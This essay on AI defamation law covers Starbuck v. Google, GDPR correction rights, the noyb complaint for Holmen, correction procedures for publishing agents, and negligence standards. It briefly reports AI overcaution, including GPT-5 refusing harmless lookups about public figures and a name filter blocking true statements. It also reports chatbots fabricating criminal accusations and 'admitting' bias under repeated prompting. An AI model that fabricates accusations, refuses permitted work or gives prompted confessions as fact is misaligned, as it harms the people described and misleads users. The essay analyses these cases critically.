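English law can hold a publisher responsible just for leaving a statement up. In *Byrne v Deane* (1937), an anonymous verse on the wall of a golf club mocked a member for supposedly telling the police about the club's illegal gambling machines. The Court of Appeal held that the proprietors had published the verse by not taking it down. The member lost anyway, because it is not defamatory to say that someone reported a crime.

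### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck's lawsuit depends heavily on notice. He alleges that in December 2023 he discovered that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution when asked. On December 13 he complained and asked for a correction in a post on X that tagged Google, its chief executive and one of its chief scientists. A Google employee contacted him the same day.

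In February 2024 Google merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini. Starbuck posted again on February 22, this time also tagging a senior director in the AI divisions, who then followed his account. Two days later the employee emailed him to say she had tried to help without success and had resigned.

Starbuck then sent two letters, which Google's legal department received on or about July 31 and August 12, 2025. His complaint lists 22 later outputs from Google's AI, dated from August 14 to October 17. Five date from August 14, about two days after Google received the second letter. Nine of the 22 concern sexual misconduct and six concern criminal charges or a criminal record. Four place him in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The other three involve abuse, neglect and false claims of military service.

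Starbuck is suing over the 22 outputs from 2025, and the court treats Bard's earlier statements only as possible evidence of what Google knew. Press coverage has confused these dates. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* relays Google's response that most of the allegations relate to hallucinations by Bard, which Google says it addressed in 2023. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) also describes the suit as about Bard.

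Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or harm. Judge Meghan Adams rejected all three arguments on July 24, 2026.

Google objected to Starbuck's claim of publication because he had not identified who received the outputs or in what circumstances. He had described two people who approached him. According to the extract from his complaint in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, one was a woman whose mothers' group had been considering whether to support his business causes. A member had looked him up and found an AI-generated biography that mentioned assault allegations. The other was a stranger who believed Starbuck had taken part in the Capitol riot.

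Adams held that Starbuck did not yet have to name anyone who had received the listed statements. She also inferred from the AI's figure of 2.8 million users that some of those users may have received them. This inference is fairly weak, because Starbuck may have prompted all 22 outputs himself.

Google also relied on *Walters*, where OpenAI won partly because of its warnings and because the reader wasn't deceived. Adams replied that the Georgia judge ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. In Delaware, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that readers believed the statement. There was also no evidence yet of which disclaimers Google's users had seen.

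On actual malice, Adams wrote that the two letters might have identified the same false claims and reached the people responsible for the AI's output, who might then have done nothing. She did not know what the letters contained, because neither side had given them to the court. Google objected that the letters had gone to lawyers, not engineers. Adams answered that many people manage such a product, and that she could not rule out that the legal department shared responsibility for policing it.

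Much of the case could depend on what the letters said. A letter saying only that Google's AI lies about Starbuck would show a general risk. If it said that the AI falsely placed him at the Capitol, the four later outputs repeating that claim would look much worse for Google. The October 17 output about a shooting is harder to connect with any letter from the summer, unless the AI had made the same claim before. James Keene's suit raises a similar question. According to Bot Mutiny, he alleges that Google kept publishing false claims until at least late September 2026, long after he told the company they were wrong.

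### Delaware's low threshold and the AI's "admissions"

To survive a motion to dismiss in Delaware, a plaintiff only has to show that success is reasonably conceivable, which the state's courts describe as close to "possible". Federal courts set a higher bar, requiring the claim to be plausible, though not probable. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion between the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, describes Delaware's pleading rules as unusually permissive. A federal judge might have dismissed Starbuck's complaint. At trial, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence of actual malice.

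Starbuck alleges that Gemini admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that he had obtained this answer with manipulative prompts, but Adams would not assume so without evidence. She thought it possible that Gemini had examined its own programming, discovered that Google designed it to defame people like Starbuck, and reported this accurately. She called the theory "sensational" but let it stand for now because the threshold was low.

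Calvert, who writes about media law for the American Enterprise Institute, highlights the same word in an article subtitled "What Happens When a Chatbot Allegedly Rats Out Its Maker?" In The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh calls the chatbot's admissions red herrings and doubts that an AI's statements are evidence of the facts. He takes more seriously the allegation that Google continued after being notified, and thinks that, if Starbuck can prove it, it might be enough to show actual malice.

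Volokh has the stronger argument on technical grounds. A user who keeps asking a model whether its makers rigged it will sometimes get a yes. Training doesn't give the model a record of what executives intended. The model also can't count the users who received an answer unless someone connects it to the company's logs. Google's logs, design documents and emails would all be better evidence than Gemini's account.

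Nothing in the case has been proved. No court has found that the 22 statements reached anyone but Starbuck, or that anybody at Google knew they were false. The July opinion is the latest reported ruling, so anyone citing the case should look for a newer one.

### Accuracy under European data-protection law

People in Europe have another way to get a false statement corrected, and they don't have to prove malice or damage to their reputation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the *controller*, whoever decides why and how to process information about identifiable people. An operator in Europe whose agent publishes profiles will usually be a controller. The main rules for a false claim are these:

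- *Accuracy* (Article 5): personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay.
- *Rectification* (Article 16): the subject can require the controller to correct inaccurate data.
- *Erasure* (Article 17): the subject can require deletion on certain grounds, for example if the processing was unlawful. An exception protects freedom of expression.
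- *Restriction* (Article 18): if the subject disputes the data's accuracy, they can require the controller to stop most uses of it while checking.
- *Notification* (Article 19): the controller must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data about a correction or erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

The controller normally has a month to respond to a request. Quill could demand that an operator correct even a small error, such as a wrong graduation year, although she couldn't sue for defamation over it. European countries must make exceptions for journalism where free expression requires it, and an operator that publishes news might qualify.

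These rules are harder to apply to a model that generates a different answer each time. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT in 2023 after regulators, led by Italy's, raised concerns. The EDPB published its *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* on May 24, 2024.

According to the law firm William Fry, the European Data Protection Board's taskforce acknowledged that OpenAI processes data to train its model, not to provide accurate information. But it was concerned that users might treat invented output as fact. OpenAI therefore had to explain that answers are probabilistic, have limited reliability and may be made up. The taskforce considered such warnings useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (Silicon Republic, *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards,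 says EDPB*, 2024).

This seems to rule out the defence that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, but the report is a weak authority. The Cross-Border Data Forum points out that it contained only preliminary views while investigations continued.

### noyb's complaint for Holmen

In March 2025, noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a child murderer. The complaint is a clear test of the GDPR's accuracy principle, which applies in Norway even though the country is outside the European Union. noyb asked the Norwegian regulator, Datatilsynet, to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust its model so that it no longer produces inaccurate results about Holmen.

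The case has been slow partly because of a dispute over which country's regulator should decide it. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base takes the lead, and OpenAI has an Irish company. In its complaint, noyb (2025) argued that the Irish office was in a shared building, was probably a formality, and did not control the language model. It accused OpenAI of seeking shelter behind an inactive Irish regulator.

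Despite the argument for keeping the case in Norway, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority by June 30, 2025. The noyb case page still listed the complaint as pending in about November 2026, a year and eight months after filing.

Evidence may also be a problem. The Decoder could not reproduce the answer with ChatGPT or four other AI systems. noyb says the memory function was off and that the false answer could be reconstructed in other accounts, but it has not published proof. Without the full chat history, outsiders can't rule out that earlier prompts influenced the answer. Anyone who finds a false AI statement about themselves should save the whole conversation, along with the date and the product's name.

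It is also unclear what OpenAI would have to delete to satisfy the complaint. The murder claim has no known source, so there may be no false document in the training data. In 2024 Hamburg's data-protection authority argued that a language model does not store personal data, in which case people's rights would cover only the system's inputs and outputs. Later that year the EDPB disagreed in part, saying that regulators have to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. If the Irish regulator finds that the model itself contains personal data about Holmen, OpenAI might have to change the model as well as its answers.

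An operator whose agent posted the same claim on a website would not have this excuse, because the operator could edit the page.

### Why a deleted error can return

Deleting an output does not change the model. The probabilities that led it to write that Quill had lost her licence remain, so a similar question can produce the claim again.

A few tests won't show whether a fix has worked. Suppose the model makes the false claim in 2% of its answers about Quill. If the developer changes nothing and asks about her ten times, there is an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that none of the answers will contain the claim. The developer would have to ask 149 times for that chance to fall below 5%. If users asked about her 1,000 times a month, about 20 of the answers would contain the false claim.

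The quickest fix is an *output filter*, a separate program that checks text after the model writes it and blocks certain content. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain names, including those of Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley, about whom it had previously made up false claims. Such a filter is reliable, but it also blocks true statements about Hood and anything about other people called Brian Hood.

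noyb criticised this approach in an earlier complaint, noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, which reached a complaint-handling unit at the Irish regulator in January 2025. ChatGPT had given a public figure the wrong birthday. OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and that it could not block the date without also blocking other information about the person.

A narrower filter blocks the false claim instead of the name. It has to match meaning, not just exact wording, since a block on "lost her licence" would miss "can no longer practise". It also stops only the claim that someone reported, so a filter for Starbuck's supposed presence at the Capitol would have let through the story about the shooting.

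Retrieval of current documents can correct an answer without retraining. If they include the engineering board's register, the next answer will reflect a change in Quill's status. But as Popchanovska and colleagues note, retrieval depends on how good, complete and recent the documents are. There may be nothing to retrieve about a private person. Documents that debunk a claim can also cause a system to repeat it, as Turley's own denial did with Bing.

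*Retraining* changes the model itself. Fine-tuning, the cheaper form, continues training on examples of the right answer. It can work well for questions like those in the examples but fail when a user asks about the subject in a different way. Popchanovska and colleagues cite studies arguing that training on human feedback, a common method, may hide problematic behaviour without removing it. A developer can also train a new model without certain documents, but that is very expensive and would not help if the claim didn't come from a document.

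For people like Holmen, the most useful change may be to train the model to decline questions about private individuals it has little information about. That would prevent fabrications nobody has reported yet, whereas correcting one false murder story might not stop the model from generating a false accusation of fraud.

Most operators can't retrain the models they use, so they have to rely on filters, retrieval and their own records. They also need to check the agent's memory, the notes it keeps between tasks. If the agent saved "Quill: licence revoked" in March, it may use the note in December even though the original post is gone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) includes inspection and deletion among the rules that an agent's memory needs.

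### A correction procedure for an agent

Suppose Quill's email about her licence has just arrived. The operator could set up the agent to handle it as follows.

1. *Receive the complaint.* Software can acknowledge the email, record the time and find the disputed sentence, but a person should read it the same day. The agent that wrote the claim should not be the one to argue with her, as the MJ Rathbun case suggests.
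2. *Suspend the claim.* The system hides the sentence and stops any scheduled post or newsletter that repeats it. It keeps a private copy of the page, the agent's log and the sources, because the operator may need them in a lawsuit and because they show how the error happened.
3. *Recheck it.* The checker goes back to the primary source, here the board's register, and confirms that the entry belongs to this Quill. Asking the model whether it made a mistake is useless, since it may apologise for a true statement or defend a false one. If the agent confused her with a namesake, the checker should review the entire profile.
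4. *Correct every copy.* The claim may also be in social media posts, translations, summaries, search snippets and the agent's memory. The checker should search for paraphrases as well as the original wording. Search engines offer forms for requesting a fresh copy of a changed page.
5. *Tell those who received it.* If the agent emailed the profile to 40 clients, the same 40 should get the correction. A note on the page can say: "An earlier version wrongly stated that Marta Quill had lost her licence. The board lists it as active." Some people would rather not have the accusation repeated, even in a correction, so the operator should ask Quill before posting the note.
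6. *Keep a record that prevents repetition.* The operator stores the false claim, details that distinguish Quill from her namesakes, the evidence and the date. A separate program compares every new draft with these records and holds anything that makes the same claim in different words.

The program should run where the agent can't edit or skip it, and the records should be kept when the model changes. The drafting model should not read them, because it might repeat the false accusations they contain. A block shouldn't be permanent. Quill could really lose her licence in 2028, so the program should let the claim through if a person confirms it with a new entry in the board's register.

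If the recheck shows that the claim was true, the operator can restore it and send Quill the evidence. If the evidence is unclear and she is a private person, the claim should stay down.

There is little research on which responses work. Popchanovska and colleagues classified the responses in 6,893 incident reports, mostly to see what organisations and others reportedly did. They did not measure whether those responses reduced harm, but they argue that denial can prolong harm by delaying the feedback that regulators, courts and the public need. That is a reason for an operator to hide a disputed claim from readers before deciding whether to admit fault.

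### Retraction statutes

Many American states have *retraction statutes*, which give publishers a chance to correct an error before facing the full cost of a lawsuit. In California, someone suing a daily or weekly news publication must generally demand a correction within 20 days of learning of the statement. If the publication prints a suitable correction within three weeks, the plaintiff can recover only specific financial losses. An agent's blog may not count as such a publication. In Florida, a plaintiff must notify certain publishers at least five days before suing, and an appeals court applied that rule to a blog in 2014.

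England has a related procedure, the *offer of amends*, in which the publisher offers a correction, an apology and compensation. If the subject refuses, the publisher can use the offer as a defence, unless the publisher knew or had reason to believe that the statement was false and defamatory. An operator who ignores a well-documented complaint could therefore lose this defence if the agent repeats the claim.

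Operators benefit under these laws from responding quickly, so they shouldn't leave a demand for correction in a shared inbox for a month. The laws can also penalise a subject who never asks for a correction, as Georgia's rule did in Walters's case.

### Complaints meant to remove true statements

An agent that deletes every statement someone complains about will soon delete true ones. A surgeon suspended for injuring patients has a reason to call a report of the suspension false. Someone might also impersonate a professional rival and ask the agent to remove the rival's licence from a directory.

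People already send false complaints to search engines to get web pages hidden. Volokh has documented dozens of forged court orders that people sent to Google for this purpose. Some people have copied a genuine news article to a new website, backdated the copy, and claimed that the original infringed copyright. AI makes it easier to write hundreds of convincing complaints, each with different wording and a plausible document attached.

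In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a request by two investment managers who wanted Google to stop linking to articles they called inaccurate. The court held that people making such a request must supply the evidence that can reasonably be expected of them, but they don't need a court judgment first. Google doesn't have to investigate the facts itself. The operator of an AI agent has less reason than a search engine to leave all the work to the complainant, because the agent wrote the statement and should have kept the sources.

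The operator can handle a complaint according to the evidence it already has for the claim. If the agent accused a private person based on a forum post, the operator should remove the claim at once, even if the complaint is one angry line. If the agent reported a politician's conviction and saved the judgment, the report can stay up while somebody checks whether the complaint contains anything new, such as a successful appeal. The operator should confirm any court order with the court that supposedly issued it, using contact details from the court's own website.

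The operator may need to confirm who is complaining, but it shouldn't demand a passport scan to fix a wrong job title. Anyone can point out that a register contradicts a profile, and the operator can settle the matter by checking the register, whoever sent the email. Identity matters more when the sender relies on something only the subject could know, or wants the agent to remove accurate information.

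## Deciding how much checking each claim needs

An operator can correct a wrong licence status in minutes, but the correction won't bring back the clients Marta Quill lost in the meantime, so it is better to catch the error before publication. Yet an agent that spent an hour confirming every job title would take too long to finish a directory. The negligence standard requires reasonable care, but it doesn't specify which claims need a glance at one web page and which need a week of phone calls.

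### The Hand formula

In January 1944, a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered whether the barge's owner had been careless to leave it unattended. He reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss the accident would cause (*L*), or *B* < *P* × *L*.

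Few precautions prevent every accident, so the calculation should count only the harm that the precaution would avoid. For an agent, the avoided harm per claim is the share of claims that are false, times the share of those the check catches, times the harm a false claim does.

Suppose 2% of an agent's claims are false, and a check costing $0.50 catches 80% of them. If a false claim does $10,000 of harm, the check prevents 0.02 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $160 of harm on average, which is well worth the cost. If a false claim does only $20 of harm, the check prevents $0.32 of harm on average, which is less than it costs. The check breaks even when a false claim does $31.25 of harm.

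An operator can use the same method to decide when to stop checking. If 20 of 1,000 claims are false and the first check catches 16 of them, four errors remain among the 984 claims that pass. Suppose a person can then check each of those claims in ten minutes, at a cost of $8 per claim, and catch half of the remaining errors. At $10,000 per error, this second check prevents about $20 of harm per claim, so it is worth doing. A third check that cost $50 per claim and again caught half of the remaining errors would prevent only about $10 of harm per claim, so it would not be worth doing.

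Checks also remove some true claims. If the $0.50 check rejects 5% of true claims, each worth $100 to readers, it loses an average of 0.98 × 0.05 × $100 = $4.90 in value per claim checked. The full cost is then $5.40 per claim, so a false claim has to do about $340 of harm before the check is worthwhile.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars debate this view of negligence, and that developers might argue AI agents are so useful that even large risks are small by comparison. But nobody has to give up agents to run a $0.50 check, so a court only needs to weigh the cost of the check against the harm it would prevent.

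Hand also held that a business can be negligent even when its whole industry skips the same cheap precaution. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. *Law Proofing the Future*, by the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026), quotes Hand's statement that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged" in taking up new equipment. A court that took this view would not excuse an operator just because other operators don't check either.

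### Who pays and who benefits

Reputation has no market price. Mark Walters admitted he had suffered no loss, while Wolf River Electric claims more than $100 million. Neither figure includes the distress of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who wonders whether his neighbours have read the false claim that he killed his children. But an operator often needs only a rough estimate of the harm. An accusation that loses Quill one small job does far more than $31.25 of harm. The error rate may be less reliable than the harm estimate, because operators rarely know it for people as obscure as Quill.

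The operator saves $0.50 by skipping the check, but Quill suffers the $10,000 loss if the claim is false. If only one in 500 people harmed by such claims discovers the claim, sues and recovers the loss, the operator expects to pay $20 per false claim. The check then saves the operator only $0.32 on average, which is less than it costs, so the operator has no financial reason to run it, even though it would prevent an average of $160 of harm.

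The one-in-500 figure is made up, but the real chance is probably low. In Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the torts scholar John Goldberg describes someone who hears from a friend that an AI system makes false statements about them. That person may never learn who else saw the statements, so they may struggle to prove any loss. A post on a public website is easier to find, but a client who hired another engineer because of it is unlikely to tell Quill.

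Small errors add up when an agent publishes a lot. If 2% of a million claims are false and each error does $20 of harm, the total harm is $400,000. Checking every claim would cost $500,000 and prevent only $320,000 of it. But rewriting the part of the agent that matches names might cost $50,000 and prevent half the errors, or $200,000 of harm. An operator who looked at one claim at a time would miss this option.

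The errors may also all harm one person. If 400 directories copy a false statement that Quill has retired, and each copy costs her $20, she loses $8,000.

### Strict liability and defective products

Before *Gertz*, American publishers could face *strict liability*, which meant having to pay for a false and damaging statement no matter how careful they had been. Almost all states now require proof of negligence, even on private matters, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*.

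Strict liability would make the operator bear Quill's loss, so it would have a reason to run every check worth its cost, and courts wouldn't have to decide which checks those were. This still depends on victims finding the claims and suing. Strict liability also makes the operator pay for errors that survive a sensible check. In the example above, 0.4% of the drafted claims are false and get past the first check, so the operator would expect to pay $40 for each claim it drafts. A true accusation may be worth thousands of dollars to the public but earn its publisher a few cents from advertising, so a strictly liable operator would drop it. An operator liable only for negligence could run the check and publish.

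In *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023), Professor Nina Brown suggests borrowing from product liability law so that courts could examine a chatbot's design instead of anyone's state of mind. Margot Kaminski's review for Jotwell gives Brown's examples of possible defects: training on data full of falsehoods, favouring sensational content over accuracy, taking no steps to reduce hallucinations, and failing to test the system.

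Brown's approach may be closer to negligence than its name suggests. Dickinson points out that "strict" product liability has drifted towards negligence for design defects, because the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. A judge would again compare the cost of a better design with the harm it would avoid. The main gain for a plaintiff is not having to find somebody who knew about the statement. Kaminski is unsure that the Supreme Court would accept this way of avoiding the actual malice requirement. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threats, the justices insisted on proof of the speaker's state of mind so that people would not be afraid to say things that were lawful but close to the legal limit.

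Another objection draws on a case about a mushroom guidebook, but the case is of limited help to a developer sued over a false accusation. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* describes two people who relied on the guidebook, ate mushrooms it identified as safe and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their claims against the publisher because the threat of liability could inhibit people from sharing ideas. But the guidebook didn't defame anyone, and defamation law has always restricted speech to protect the people it is about.

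Higher courts have not yet ruled on whether AI output can be a defective product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let design-defect claims go ahead in a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had used Character.AI's chatbots. *The Listener's First Amendment* reports that the case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. Product liability would also fall mostly on developers. If an operator tells a well-designed model to expose bad engineers and turns off the checks, the operator is at fault.

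### Negligence and supervision

In *Negligent AI Speech* (2023), Jane Bambauer asks when an AI company owes a duty of care for what its product generates. Her article is about physical injury, such as poisoning, so it doesn't directly provide a rule for harm to reputations. She concludes that existing rules could be too broad, too narrow or both, depending on which analogy judges choose. They might compare an AI system to a book, whose publisher owes readers little, or to a professional adviser, who owes clients a good deal.

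Bambauer's most useful analogy compares an agent to a precocious child who wanders off. A parent can be liable for failing to supervise such a child, and a court would ask what the parent had done to notice and stop recurring harm. In a case against an agent's operator, the court would ask whether anyone sampled the agent's posts and whether anything changed after the first complaint.

Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, defends negligence as the main basis for holding developers of large models liable, because it is general and flexible. But that flexibility means an operator can't be sure in advance which checks a jury will expect.

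In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard to make the duty more definite. The agent would have to get confirmation before any high-risk act, including one that is irreversible, has legal consequences or affects a third party. It would also need safeguards in proportion to the risk, such as checking sources before making factual claims, and would have to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. If the logs were missing, a court could hold that against whoever controlled them.

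Yao notes that coding agents already ask permission to run commands or use the network, and wants similar controls on publishing factual claims. A general permission to send replies would not cover defamatory accusations. A court could easily see whether a confirmation step existed. But nearly every sentence about Quill affects a third party, and an operator who had to confirm each one would soon approve them out of habit.

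### Notice and warnings

Eugene Volokh's best-known proposal, "notice-and-blocking", applies after somebody reports an error. The developer would add the reported falsehood to a table and take reasonable, though not perfect, steps to filter later answers against it. Volokh would not make the developer investigate a real dispute, such as one between a credible source and the person it accuses. His rule takes little work to follow because it focuses on claims that someone has already challenged, but it doesn't prevent a false claim from being published the first time, and it doesn't help people who never hear of a claim and so can't report it.

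Volokh also thinks a developer could be negligent even before anyone complains if it left out a reasonable safeguard. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he describes asking ChatGPT for law professors who had been convicted of crimes. It named one who had supposedly faced plagiarism allegations, then withdrew the claim when he asked for more detail. He suggests that software could automatically recheck an answer that seems to allege misconduct. This would focus checking where errors do the most harm, although checking against sources is more reliable than asking the model again. He also found that OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 in 2023 discussed many kinds of harmful content but didn't mention libel, defamation or reputation.

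More recent proposals divide these duties among the parties. *Defamation by AI* (2026) would give developers heightened liability after notice, hold businesses that deploy AI to a negligence standard that varies with context, and hold end users to an actual malice standard. This division suits a bank that offers a chatbot to its customers, but the person who deploys an agent is often also its user. A court would then have to decide which role applied before it could decide how careful that person should have been.

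In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves (2025) argue that the law needs "breathing space" for hallucinations because some are unavoidable. Under their proposal, developers would have to warn users and keep search records for a limited time. In return, the law would treat developers like distributors of information, such as bookshops, which are generally liable only if they know or have reason to know that an item is defamatory. The records might show who saw a statement, which could help with the problem Goldberg raised. The law would treat users who carelessly spread a false statement like incompetent or unscrupulous journalists. An operator whose agent posts an accusation about Quill would probably fall into this group, so the developer's warning would count against the operator instead of protecting it.

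Leaving the checking to readers works badly because they have little reason to do it. Volokh writes in The Volokh Conspiracy that people will often stop researching once they have an AI system's answer if they have little at stake, even if the person it describes has a great deal at stake. A client who reads that Quill has lost her licence can just call the next engineer on the list. Checking the register would take the client a few minutes and mostly benefit Quill, who never agreed to depend on the client to check.

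### The cost of suppressing true reports

Strict checking requirements can also do harm. In October 2015, when the blood-testing company Theranos was selling tests to patients, the *Wall Street Journal* questioned whether the company could do what it claimed. American regulators did not charge its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, with fraud until March 2018, and a jury convicted her in January 2022. A rule that allowed accusations only after an official finding would have kept patients uninformed for years.

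The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* describes how lawsuits could suppress accurate information. Defending a case is expensive even for a company that wins, and jurors may misjudge technical evidence about what was feasible, so companies may limit what their AI systems write about real people. Rich companies can pay for lawyers and insurance that new competitors may not be able to afford. Dickinson, who would leave the matter to ordinary defamation law, adds that large technology firms tend to shape the detailed regulations meant to restrain them. The James Madison Institute (2025) warns that treating language models as the publishers of everything they generate could destroy the technology.

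Volokh calls the choice over negligence hard, and quotes Justice Byron White's remark that other businesses have to pay for the damage they cause. One of his arguments for protecting AI companies is that a reporter can take extra care over a particular story, while a company may be unable to do so for each answer its chatbot gives. That argument is much weaker for an agent preparing an article, because the agent has time to check it. Goldberg thinks too little liability is the more realistic danger, because Congress may shield AI companies as it once shielded websites.

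Some evidence suggests that models already refuse harmless questions about people. *ToolSmith* (2026) tested agents that search the web to answer questions, including who was in a photograph and where a researcher worked. GPT-5 declined some of these questions even when the answer was a widely available fact about a public figure. The refusals counted as wrong answers, and on some of the tests GPT-5 scored lower than two smaller open models. *ToolSmith* attributes the refusals to privacy and identification policies, so they don't show that libel law was the cause. Refusing to identify strangers in photographs protects people from stalkers, but it is less clear whom a model protects by refusing to look up a researcher's employer.

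ChatGPT's filter on the names of Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley is a better example of what Volokh fears, because it blocked true statements along with false ones.

### What developers' rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, commits the company to protecting people's privacy. Zvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the headings of an earlier version, including "Protect people's privacy" and a restriction on sensitive personal data. In one of the spec's examples, a model may give out a public official's office phone number but not a personal one.

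These privacy rules are about revealing true information, so a model could follow them perfectly and still invent a criminal conviction for Quill. The spec deals with accuracy mainly through general rules, such as expressing uncertainty, which apply to claims about any subject, not just people.

Developers' contracts come closer to requiring verification. In its terms of use, OpenAI tells customers to evaluate output for accuracy before sharing it, with human review where appropriate. In 2024, Anthropic's usage policy classed the automatic publication of journalistic content as high-risk and required a qualified professional to review consumer-facing content in such areas before release. An operator whose agent posts unreviewed accusations may be breaking its agreement with the developer. Quill probably couldn't enforce that agreement, but her lawyer could use it to argue that the operator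 knew checking was necessary.

### A graded standard

The following scale is a proposal, not existing law. An operator who followed it could still lose a lawsuit, particularly in England, where a publisher who defends a statement as true has to prove it. The scale starts with how much damage a claim would do if it were false.

| Level | Example | Evidence needed before publication |
|---|---|---|
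| 1. Minor detail | "Quill graduated in 2009" | One reliable source, with something besides the name to show that it is about her |
| 2. Fact that readers rely on | "Quill is a licensed engineer" | A recent check of the register or another primary source |
| 3. Criticism of someone's work, or denial of a qualification | "Quill made an error in the load calculations" | An official finding, or a primary document confirmed by an independent source; the subject's answer; a person's approval |
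| 4. Accusation of crime, dishonesty, violence or sexual misconduct | "Quill faked the load tests" | An official finding and a search for appeals, with a person's approval; or an investigation led by a human editor, including the subject's answer |

A claim at Level 2 or 3 moves up one level if at least two of these are true:

- The subject has no public role in the matter.
- The text will reach a large audience, or go directly to the subject's employer or clients.
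- The operator can't easily undo the error, for example because the text is going out by email.

If an editable web page with few readers says Quill is licensed, it meets only the first condition, so the agent can check the register and publish. A newsletter to 5,000 engineers meets all three, so a person should also look at the register entry. Level 1 claims stay at Level 1, because even 5,000 readers will do little with a wrong graduation year. A small audience never lowers a claim's level, because Quill can lose her largest contract over one message to the wrong client.

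The subject's public role also matters at Level 4. If several serious news organisations have done their own reporting on a bribery accusation against a minister, an agent could report that the accusation exists, provided it includes the minister's denial, a person approves, and local law allows it. It should not report a similar accusation against a private engineer, even under the same conditions.

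The expensive checks at Level 4 are easy to justify with Hand's formula. Suppose 30% of accusations from online forums are false and each false one does $100,000 of harm. If an editor's investigation catches 80% of the false ones, it prevents an average of $24,000 of harm per accusation, an amount that would pay for several weeks of work.

An agent should leave out a claim if it lacks the evidence required for the claim's level or can't be sure whom the evidence is about. It should also leave out an accusation if the case has ended and it can't find the result, or if nobody is available to read the subject's reply. Some true claims don't belong in the text either, such as a private person's old shoplifting conviction in a staff profile. The agent shouldn't hint at a claim it has left out, for example by writing "questions remain about Quill's work." If omitting a claim would make the article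 misleading, the agent should hold the article and tell the operator why.

An agent can warn people about a danger without naming the person who may be responsible. If the Tarn Street bridge has failed an inspection, the agent can report that at once from the inspection record without mentioning Quill. The operator can send any evidence against her to the engineering board, which can demand documents to find out who was responsible.

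The agent will sometimes assign the wrong level, so it should choose the higher one when in doubt, and a person should regularly review a random sample from each level. If a reviewer checks 300 random Level 2 claims and finds no errors, the operator can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. Six errors would mean the rate is probably near 2%, and the operator can use that estimate in Hand's formula instead of a guess.
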